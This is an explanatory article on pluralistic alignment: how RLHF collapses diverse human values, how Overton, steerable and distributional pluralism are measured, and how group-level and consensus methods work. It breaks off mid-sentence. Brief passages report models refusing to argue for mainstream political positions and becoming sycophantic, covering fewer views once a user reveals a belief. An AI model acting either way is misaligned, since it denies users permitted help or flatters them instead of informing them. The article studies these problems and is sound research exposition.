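# Pluralistic alignment: accommodating diverse values in AI systems by group or by individual

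## What pluralistic alignment is and what it aims for

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people whose values differ. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on human intentions and values. The usual methods steer a system toward a single target, roughly the average of what many people prefer. Researchers in pluralistic alignment hold that many questions have no such target, and that a system should use disagreement among people as information. Most of their work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a single model answers users in many countries who disagree about religion, politics and family life.

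A user might tell a chatbot that their 84-year-old parent can no longer live alone, and ask whether to take the parent in. Part of the answer is factual, such as what a care home costs and how much nursing the parent needs. The rest depends on what adult children owe their parents, how much of their own lives they may keep for themselves, and whether old people do better with relatives or with professionals. Reasonable people disagree about these questions, but the chatbot still has to reply.

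### How many people's ratings become one model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any voice but follows instructions poorly. All later training is called post-training. The tool most closely associated with it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to Lambert's 2025 book of the same name.

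*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into two steps. First, raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Then the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for changing the model too much. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same goal but trains on the raters' picks without a separate reward model.

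The individual raters drop out of the process at the reward model. An answer gets one score, whoever asks the question, and the later training magnifies small differences in score. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the model that this training would ideally produce:

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability in the base model × exp(β × reward)

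The number β grows as the penalty gets weaker, and a large β can turn a slim majority among raters into a nearly uniform answer. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the answer "take your parent in" and 45 prefer "do not", and the base model gives each answer half the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for turning such choices into scores, scores the first answer about 0.2 points higher. The trained model then gives that answer 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 10, and 98% when β is 20.

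Early RLHF projects treated disagreement between raters as a flaw in the data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) presents low agreement as a complication for quality control, even though many of the comparisons had no clear right answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the raters who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and treats this as a high rate. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers had also selected for agreement by labelling a small sample themselves and keeping the applicants who agreed with them most.

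Some disagreement is plain error, from a tired rater or a misread prompt. Screening of this kind removes those errors, but it also removes differences in values. In *Position*, which laid out a research programme for pluralistic alignment, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF treats human variation as noise when it is signal. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the "human preferences" a model learns are the judgments of hired annotators, while the managers and clients above those annotators often decide which values take priority.

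### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's choice or ranking among particular options, such as two answers from a chatbot. A value is a lasting priority, such as security or independence, that shapes a person's preferences across situations. RLHF in its basic form collects raters' preferences but not their reasons, so two people who make the same choice for different reasons look the same in the data. For example, two users might both prefer an answer that recommends a care home for a parent, one because they put the parent's safety first and the other because they put their own career first. These users may well disagree about whether to visit every weekend.

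People's values also affect which reply they want when their request doesn't mention values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of users who write about struggling with a loss, some of whom want a reply that affirms their faith while others want a secular one. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, starts from a person's judgments and infers a "value profile", a short written description of the values that could explain them. Sorensen also notes that values vary within one person as well as between people, which makes any such description provisional.

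Training on preferences can change which values a model's answers express even when nobody states a value. Dierking and colleagues trained models to take one side in everyday decisions, such as the individualist side over the collectivist one, and excluded all questions about work and family from the training. The models still took the trained side on work and family questions, about as strongly as on new questions from the training topics. Raters may therefore influence how a model answers questions about an ageing parent even if they never saw such a question.

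### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues offer several reasons for wanting pluralistic systems. Users want to customise their tools, which requires systems that can vary. General-purpose models serve very different people, so developers learn little from a single averaged objective about how well a model serves any of them. Modelling who holds which view can make it easier to trace a decision to its source. Many societies see accepting competing values as good in itself. Exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. A single system that makes the same judgments everywhere can also spread the same unfairness everywhere. These reasons do not all favour the same design. Customisation favours fitting a system to its user, whereas deliberation favours showing users views they do not hold.

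Accordingly, the paper defines three forms of pluralism, and much later work has taken over its terms.

**Overton pluralism** means giving the whole range of reasonable answers to a contested question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Such a model would tell the user with the ageing parent about moving the parent in, paid care at home, a care home, and dividing duties among siblings, with the considerations behind each. Sorensen and colleagues admit that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and that deciding badly produces false balance, in which a weak position appears as strong as a well-supported one. Overton pluralism also needs long answers, so it is of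 little use where a reply must be short.

**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, group or value when asked to. If the user asks for advice from a Confucian point of view, or asks the model to put the parent's own wishes first, the reply should do so. This is meant to help people who cannot use a model because it has been trained too heavily toward an outlook they don't share. Developers must again decide what to permit, since some perspectives are hateful. A broad label such as a nationality can also lead to stereotypes, because it ignores differences among the people it describes.

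**Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a specified population gives it. If 60% of a country's adults would take the parent in, the model recommends it in 60% of its replies. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey or pilot a questionnaire. It is much less useful to a worried user who asks once, because they get a single answer picked at random from that distribution. Sorensen and colleagues note that the model will express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, that a general chatbot has no obvious target population, and that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer. They add that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism at once.

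### Whose judgments count

These definitions concern what a model should do with disagreement. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate this from the question of whose judgments decide whether the model has succeeded. They call these people the human reference, though "reference population" is also common. A claim that a model "represents diverse views" is unclear unless it specifies these people, because a model can match a population as a whole and misrepresent every group in it. For example, suppose a population has two equally large groups, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second would take the parent in. A model that estimates 20% for the first and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but its overall figure of 50% is correct.

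Proposals differ in the unit they serve, and the answer about the parent changes with it.

A population-level system treats everyone the same. Ordinary RLHF produces one kind, which gives a single answer that pleases the average rater, perhaps a warm recommendation to take the parent in if the house has room. A pluralistic kind would set out the main options and people's reasons for each, and leave the choice to the user.

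A group-level system adapts to a country, community or demographic group. For example, a user might ask how to care for an ageing parent. If surveys showed that most adults in the user's country expect children to house their ageing parents, the system might assume the parent will live with the user and give advice on adapting the bathroom and sharing the work with siblings. A user elsewhere who asked the same question might get advice on choosing a care home.

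An individual-level system relies on what it has learned about the user. For example, the user may have said in earlier conversations that they value independence most, that they work night shifts, and that they once promised their parent never to use a care home. The system might then suggest renting a flat nearby for the parent and hiring a carer, regardless of what the user's neighbours would do.

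Wu and Bodhwani treat this kind of personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but not part of it, because predicting one user's preferences correctly does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. This is sound as a rule about evidence, but it does not rule out accommodating values by individual. A system that fitted each user well would meet much of the demand that motivates pluralism, and the definition of steerable pluralism already allows a model to follow one person's stated values. A further complication is that the parent in the example is what Ziems and colleagues call an indirect stakeholder, someone who does not use the system but is affected by its answers.

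### Whether alignment training narrows the range of answers

If RLHF treats disagreement as noise, post-trained models should give a narrower range of answers than their base models. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. For 741 questions that pollsters had asked in both Japan and the United States, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with those shares.

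Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each diverges from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. Identical distributions score 0. With logarithms to base 2, distributions that share no answer score 1, and the score is 0.56 if people split evenly between two answers and the model always gives one of them.

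For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance to Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 in the base model to 0.51 in the post-trained one. It rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for the larger of two Llama 2 models from Meta, but only from 0.42 to 0.43 for OpenAI's GPT-3. For comparison, Japanese and American respondents are 0.26 apart, so even the base version of Gemma was further from Japanese opinion than Americans are. The post-trained Gemma had not moved toward American opinion either, and ended up 0.52 away from it. It had concentrated its answers on fewer options and resembled neither public.

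*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) interpreted such results more favourably. It put open-ended questions, many of them controversial, to base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, and sampled five answers to each. The trained model's answers resembled one another more, but they were also much longer, and far more of them presented both sides. Most base-model answers just said yes or no. When the trained model left out something that a base model had included, the missing material tended to be unhelpful. The paper concluded that training had mostly filtered out poor content and gathered several views into one reply, a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. The two findings are compatible because the survey test makes a model choose a single letter, so it cannot present several views in one answer.

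Both studies used models that are now old, but newer models show the same pattern on surveys. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between model and human answers on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.088 to 0.274 for Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. Llama 3.1 8B changed less, from 0.108 to 0.163. These figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences without the final square root, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures.

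The favourable reading, that models gather many views into one reply, has less support on everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, one of them a balanced answer, and had 21 models respond freely to the same prompts. If the reading were right, the models' responses should have been close to the balanced answer. Instead, their English responses almost always favoured secular values and self-expression over tradition and security. They covered the scores of only 41% of the participants. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way. The study shows a narrow range, but it did not include base models, so it does not show that post-training caused it.

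The best evidence on what causes this loss of diversity comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models released with a copy from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt at every stage and measured how much they differed in meaning. The version built to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's diversity in its first stage, when it learned to imitate the output of two other models. Another version, with more varied training data, lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage. Models that skipped both stages and were trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93%. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the use of human ratings.

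Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the loss in diversity came from removing wrong answers. On tasks with verifiable answers, they recomputed diversity among correct answers only. For following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, which suggests that the range of correct answers had narrowed, but for one set of programming problems only 38% remained. This check is impossible for questions about values, which have no answer key. The reasoning model's loss was among the steepest there, at 78% on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. Its answers on PRISM still contradicted one another quite often, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or confusion.

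Other recent findings are evidence against a simple collapse in the diversity of models' answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), ordinary statistical models also predicted survey answers that varied too little, which suggests that part of the narrowness comes from the prediction task itself. Removing safety training slightly widened the range of one language model's answers but considerably narrowed another's. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct factual claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. They found that variety had grown over three years, although every model still offered less than a web search.

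Measurement is also a problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent claim that language models all converge on the same few ideas. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and found real concentration, with 80.5% of the answers mentioning a river, but also a long tail of other images. The original work had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have given more varied answers. The survey comparisons avoid this problem because they compare models' answers directly with people's.

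A narrow default is also less serious if a user can easily override it. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples contained a traditional answer. When they asked for four responses that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, so the models could evidently produce the missing views. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability, in which a model can no longer adopt another perspective even on request. Group-level and individual-level systems depend on steerability because most of them work by giving one shared model information about the group or person it serves.

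Training does seem to weaken this ability. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues made 76 comparisons on tasks where a model had to adapt to examples in its prompt, such as one person's earlier opinions. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, models trained hard toward one side of a value gradually stopped following instructions to take the other side. On most of the questions where they failed, they also could not tell which answer expressed which side, though the experiments do not establish that one failure caused the other. The training was deliberately one-sided and harsher than what commercial models undergo. After brief extra training in matching answers to perspectives, a Llama model whose steerability had fallen close to zero followed instructions to take either side on more than 90% of new questions, and it largely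 kept its original default.

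## The case for one shared model that covers or reconciles the range of views

Some decisions cannot be adapted to each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) lists online moderation, organ exchange and food donation among the areas where AI systems already inform decisions on behalf of many people. A kidney goes to one patient, and a forum either removes a post or leaves it up. People who disagree about these outcomes have to live with the same one, so somebody must reconcile their values, however accurately a system models each person.

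Private advice can affect several people too. Suppose a brother and sister each ask a chatbot about their ageing parent. If it advises the brother, who values family duty, to take the parent in, and the sister, who values independence, to choose a care home, they will come to the family meeting with different plans. A shared answer with both options gives them a common starting point and shows each of them a view they don't hold. Adapting to the user can remove that benefit. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that models covered fewer of the crowd's views once a user had revealed a belief, an effect of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

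A shared model is also easier to hold to account. A developer can publish one set of principles for the public to criticise and vote on, whereas the public cannot debate millions of private profiles. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is a matter of governance, and that the people a system affects need institutions through which they can contest its objectives. LaCroix does not conclude that everyone should share one model, but people can contest a decision together more easily when it applies to all of them.

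### Answers that cover the reasonable views

The most direct approach is Overton pluralism. Lake and colleagues found that ordinary training already moves models some way towards it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models for it explicitly in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*.

They began with ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 social situations, each with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed duplicates and added material until each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They also trained a small model to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective. The language model then learned to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. A matching program compared the list with the reference perspectives and counted each reference only once, so two paraphrases could not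 both earn credit. Each answer received a reward with three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + distinctness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage depends on the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and distinctness depends on the share of the answer's own perspectives that don't repeat one another. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The distinctness term was necessary because, without it, one model's answers kept getting longer during training, which raised coverage without adding new perspectives.

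After this training, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 47.2 out of 100 on the researchers' own test, up from 27.3 when they only prompted it for several perspectives. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with a similar prompt. The score estimates how fully an answer expresses the reference perspectives, but a language model wrote those perspectives, so the test partly measures how well one model reproduces another's list. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, a test built from people's own views, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, the trained Qwen model 0.428 and the untrained Qwen model 0.337. Training brought a small model close to a leading one, but its answers still did not cover everyone's views.

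Coverage is also not enough for a good answer. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the presented views that people support. If people hold six views and an answer presents ten, including five of the six, its coverage is 83% but its validity is 50%. The reward that Fu and colleagues used has no term for validity, so a model loses little reward by adding a distinct perspective that nobody holds.

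For OvertonBench itself, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let people supply the views and judge the coverage. They recruited 1,208 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions. Fifteen were political and the rest concerned everyday values, including whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant took three questions, and did three things for each:

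1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated, from 1 to 5, how well the answers of eight models represented that view.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4. The model's score was the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

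Scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it gives a score of only 0.69. On gun control, where the algorithm found six viewpoints, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two and the other seven models covered none.

A common objection to shared answers is that they fit nobody in particular. Results from a second version of the score, which weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, give this objection some support. A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models scored lower. One possible cause is that an answer can mention a reader's position without making the reader feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may also reach an average of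 4 less easily because their ratings vary more.

The unweighted scores call for some caution because a view held by two people counts as much as one held by forty. About 60 people answered each question, and on one question the algorithm found 19 viewpoints, an average of about three people each. The groups do reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

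More recent models are not clearly better. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings for three newer models on the political questions. Based on these predictions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, both below o4-mini, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. For the original eight models, the predictions gave a ranking similar to the one from people's ratings, but they overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, more than the gap between most neighbouring models.

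Wider coverage increases the risk of false balance. Sorensen and colleagues' definitions partly guard against this by treating a question as having a correct answer, rather than a range of views, if evidence settles it or nearly everyone agrees on it. A chatbot should not offer several perspectives on whether two of the parent's medicines are dangerous together. For contested questions, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but say language models do this badly. OvertonBench does not check whether models state this, because participants judge only whether an answer represents their own view.

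Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable. In OvertonBench, participants' statements and votes determine the list. In deployed models, the developers largely decide through training. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models will argue for, found that most models would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing liberal ones. Most would argue for quite extreme left-liberal positions. A developer could cite safety to defend a model's refusal to argue for authoritarianism, but not its refusal to argue for free-market liberalism, which is a mainstream position in many democracies. However, the range of positions that Meta's Llama models would argue for grew with each generation from Llama 2 to Llama 4.

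### Statements that a divided group can accept

A list of views still leaves the brother and sister with a decision to make. A model can instead write a statement that people who disagree are willing to endorse. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind to write such statements, with 3,211 participants in Britain.

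Participants in groups of four or five each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model generated 16 candidate statements from the opinions. A reward model then used each participant's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. A formula combined these predictions into a group score for each candidate, and the system picked the candidate with the highest score. The participants rated the selected statements, and the researchers used the ratings to train the next version. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this system predicted each person's reaction separately before combining the predictions with a rule that anyone could inspect.

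More than 70% of the time, participants preferred these statements to those of a model that had only received instructions, and more than 65% of the time they preferred them to the best opinion written by a group member. The second comparison was easier to win because members had written to express their own views, not to persuade the others. In a further experiment, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, and those members were more likely to disagree with the result. This is better evidence that the statements were more than agreeable generalities.

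The speed-limit question shows what such a statement can leave out. Two of three participants were broadly content with the existing limits. The third wanted lower ones, to cut pollution, fuel use and deaths. The model's statement described the current limits as appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and educating drivers about fuel and pollution. It partly reflected the third participant's reasons but left out the proposal to lower the limits.

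In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system inspired by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action. The system drafts a group statement, collects each member's criticisms and writes a revised version. Small British groups used it to discuss topics such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The revised statements also gave prominence to dissenting opinions instead of simply following the majority.

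Groups were less divided after this process, whereas groups whose members only shared their opinions were not, so the drafting and criticism seem to have reduced the division. This weakens one argument for a shared answer, because seeing other people's views did not bring people closer together in these experiments, though it may help users understand those views.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, responds that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. A brother and sister could both approve a well-written text without ever having the conversation they needed. The method also requires a known group whose members write down their opinions and check the draft. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no such group for most questions, so it would have to predict agreement from a sample of people.

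### How much each person's approval should count

Any system that predicts each person's approval needs a rule for combining the predictions. Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions, formulas that turn individual scores into one score for the group. Sorensen and colleagues propose the same family for tests in which a model must satisfy a "jury" of people:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

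Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of n people, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. At α = 1 it gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As α rises towards infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, so only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose four siblings rate two plans for their parent's care from 1 to 10. Under plan A, one sister gives up her job to care for the parent. Her three siblings rate this plan 9 and she rates it 1. Under plan B, all four share the cost of a paid carer, and each rates it 6.

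| | Ratings | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9, 9, 9, 1 | **7** | 5.2 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | **6** | **6** |

Plan A scores higher under the arithmetic mean, while plan B scores higher under the geometric mean and the minimum. The preferred plan switches when α is about 0.63. The ratings don't determine the right value of α, which expresses a moral view about how far three people's gains can make up for one person's loss.

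Plan B seems fairer because the sister would bear almost the whole burden of plan A. But in a population of millions, judging answers by the minimum would let one person block an answer that suits everyone else. MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that applies the minimum to groups instead of individuals, reduces this problem. Plan B also suits nobody especially well, and three of the four siblings would prefer plan A. A rule that protects the worst-off person will often choose such answers.

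All these rules assume that a score means the same thing from everyone. If the sister is a harsh rater whose 1 for plan A corresponds to a 3 on her siblings' scale, plan A's geometric mean rises to 6.8 and it wins. Sorensen and colleagues mention a simpler option, which is to count how many people's scores exceed a threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold. Plan B wins by four people to three with a threshold of 5, while plan A wins by three to none with a threshold of 7.

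Freedman uses rankings to avoid comparing scores. Each juror is a small reward model that represents one person. The language model proposes several answers, every juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman's main experiments use instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. This rule keeps the near-duplicate answers that language models tend to produce from splitting the vote of like-minded jurors.

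It is unclear how much the rule matters in practice. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement between their welfare functions. One possible reason is that their model drafted every candidate to please the whole group, so it rarely offered anything like plan A. Freedman simulated jurors with moral outlooks meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and tried four voting rules on three questions. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but mixed juries did so in only one of three. On gender equality, the mixed jury chose the 16th-century jury's answer under two rules and the 20th-century jury's answer under the other two. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the experiment shows that a voting rule can decide an outcome but not how often this would happen among real people.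 Impossibility theorems also show that no voting rule has every desirable property, so a shared model needs a public justification for the rule it uses.

### Principles chosen by the public

The public can also choose the principles behind a model's answers instead of the answers themselves. This idea builds on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to these principles, and an AI system then uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Those judgments replace many of the human ratings in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate a written list more easily than the individual choices of hired raters. But in the original method, the company's staff choose the principles.

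Huang, Siddarth and colleagues let the public make that decision in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the public's model performed as well or better, so public input need not make a model less capable. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes such projects as the clearest existing way for public deliberation to shape a model's behaviour, and as a source of legitimacy for that behaviour.

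General principles win votes more easily than specific ones, but agreeing on them leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. Most people could support both "respect the user's freedom to choose" and "consider everyone an answer affects". When a user wants to put a reluctant parent in a care home, these principles conflict, and which one prevails depends on the training process. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a constitution or a broad consensus may be valuable but doesn't necessarily preserve the diversity of opinion, so they ask researchers to report both the benefit and any loss in the range of views covered.

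Control over the process matters as much as the vote. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to shape AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, they found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encouraged other forms of participation that might come from outside the technology industry. A company that organises its own consultation usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the result. A binding commitment to follow the outcome would answer part of this criticism, but the company would still have chosen the questions.

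A public choice also goes out of date. Freedman asks readers to imagine that the researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 had built AI with the values of their time. Many people would now find its judgments repressive, and its wide use would have made those values harder to change. Repeating the whole training process whenever opinion shifts would cost too much, so Freedman's system learns a small set of basic preference dimensions once and describes each juror by a few weights on them. To update the jury, developers ask new people to make a few comparisons, calculate their weights and retire the oldest jurors.

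Freedman also calculates how far such a jury can lag behind the public. If the jury is drawn from the last ω survey rounds and the public's values move by at most δ between rounds, the age of the jurors' views adds an error of at most (ω − 1)δ/2. For five rounds, this error is at most 2δ. Using only the latest round avoids it, but the jury then has fewer members and so represents the public less precisely. The bound also allows for error in estimating each juror's weights. In the simulations, with 20 comparisons per juror, the estimated weights ordered pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the time.

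### Norms for a role

All the methods so far start from what people prefer or approve. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject that starting point in a 2024 philosophical paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences are a poor record of values, partly because some values cannot be traded off on a single scale. Rational choice theory also gives no guidance on which preferences deserve to count, so a preference for humiliating someone is added up like any other. *Positive Alignment* quotes a similar criticism, that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are useful data but not what a system should aim at.

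An alternative to adding up preferences is to align a system with standards appropriate to its social role. Everyone with a stake in that role would negotiate and agree on the standards. People already treat human professionals this way. A judge, for example, should follow rules of evidence and fairness that even the losing side can accept, rather than add up the preferences of the two parties and the public gallery. For a general-purpose assistant, suitable norms might include honesty about facts, respect for the user's decisions, and refusal to help one person harm another.

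In the siblings' case, an assistant following such norms would describe the drawbacks of each plan honestly, point out that one sister would bear most of the burden of plan A, ask what the parent wants, and leave the decision to the family. It would not need to calculate whether three ratings of 9 outweigh one rating of 1. People with very different views of filial duty could accept this conduct, much as they accept the same rules for a family doctor. This is a stronger basis for a shared model than an average of their opinions because they have to agree on less.

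The proposal still depends on who takes part in the negotiation, and weaker parties may accept poor terms. It also does not require a single model, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many AI systems with different roles and purposes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further, criticising pluralistic alignment for combining many people's preferences into a single choice and favouring a decentralised system with many sources of authority over AI.

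Agreed norms also don't settle many of the assumptions that useful advice depends on. An honest and respectful assistant advising on care for an older person must still decide whether to start with adapting the bathroom or choosing a care home, and users' expectations about this differ between countries.

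## The case for accommodating groups, and why most work does so

Most research that measures a model against a stated population works at the level of groups. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by 14 October 2026 and classified 29 papers by the three forms of pluralism and by three kinds of reference population. Some papers appear more than once, so there are 38 entries. Of these, 17 concern countries or regions and 14 concern subgroups such as age groups or religions, so groups account for about four in five entries. The other 7 concern whole populations.

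The count shows that researchers who compare a model with a population usually choose a country or a demographic group over the public as a whole. It does not measure how rare individual-level work is, because Wu and Bodhwani exclude individuals by design. They also left 41 related works out of the grid because these did not specify both a form of pluralism and a population backed by real human data.

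All four entries on Overton pluralism in the grid concern whole populations, and no paper there includes a model that covers the range of views within one country or group. The group-level work would give a user in India a typical Indian answer, or a distribution of Indian answers, but not an overview of what people in India disagree about.

### Why groups are a convenient unit

Social scientists have already collected data on people's values across many countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Integrated Values Survey, a joint release of two long-running survey programmes, holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Interviewers meet participants face to face and speak local languages, and the nationally representative samples typically include at least 1,200 people. Data on which chatbot answers people prefer is much scarcer outside the West. PRISM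 covers 75 countries, but it has nine participants each from India and Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe.

Estimating a group average also requires very little data from each person. If 1,200 randomly chosen adults each answer one question and 60% say they would take in an ageing parent, the true share is probably within about 3 percentage points of 60%. But those answers are of almost no use for predicting how any one of those adults would answer the next question. Sorensen and colleagues note that modelling each juror precisely in their proposed juries may require a lot of data, and suggest that developers could reduce the amount by grouping people, for example by nationality.

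The advantage of grouping people shrinks as the groups get smaller. Two sexes, four age bands and three levels of education make 24 groups, which average 50 people each in a sample of 1,200. With 50 people, the margin of error on a 60% share is about 14 percentage points. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report how many people each subgroup figure is based on. They also ask them to check questions on which groups agree, because a model that shows differences there is producing stereotypes.

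Groups also make it possible to check whether a system treats people fairly. When 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour taking the parent in, the model that reverses these shares gets the overall total right but is wrong about both groups. Wu and Bodhwani measure its error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance is 0 for the population as a whole but 0.6 for each group, because the model is off by 0.6 on both "take the parent in" and "do not", and half of 1.2 is 0.6.

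The example is hypothetical, but it is a strong argument for recording group membership when testing a model, even one that gives everyone the same answer. The same problem could occur within a country, where a model could match the overall distribution of answers exactly while swapping the answers of young and old people, or of towns and villages.

Groups can have claims of their own on how an AI system behaves. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of online communities in which under-represented users face extra harassment. Such a community could align its moderation system to a jury that features those users, whose views would carry little weight in a representative sample of the public. Speakers of a language may likewise want a model that does not treat their way of life as an exception. Developers have built regional models for this purpose, including Nanda for Hindi and Jais for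 Arabic. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which such models wrote the local language fluently but still expressed American values.

Social norms are another reason to consider groups. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theory from the 1960s that treats a norm as a pattern in what members of a group approve of. One person's ratings cannot reveal such a pattern. If a forum's members agree that medical questions should be answered with facts, not opinions, a system that moderates the forum or answers questions there has reason to follow that rule even when one member would prefer otherwise.

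Finally, a group-level system doesn't need a record of anyone's past conversations, because it can work from a country setting or a stated membership. This gives users some privacy, but religion and ethnicity are themselves sensitive, and a system that guesses them from a user's writing would obtain information the user never chose to disclose.

### Community models that advise a main model

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built a system in which several small models, each trained on the writing of one community, advise a large one. They took copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained each on a different body of text. The standard set has six, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment. What the main model does with the comments depends on the form of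 pluralism:

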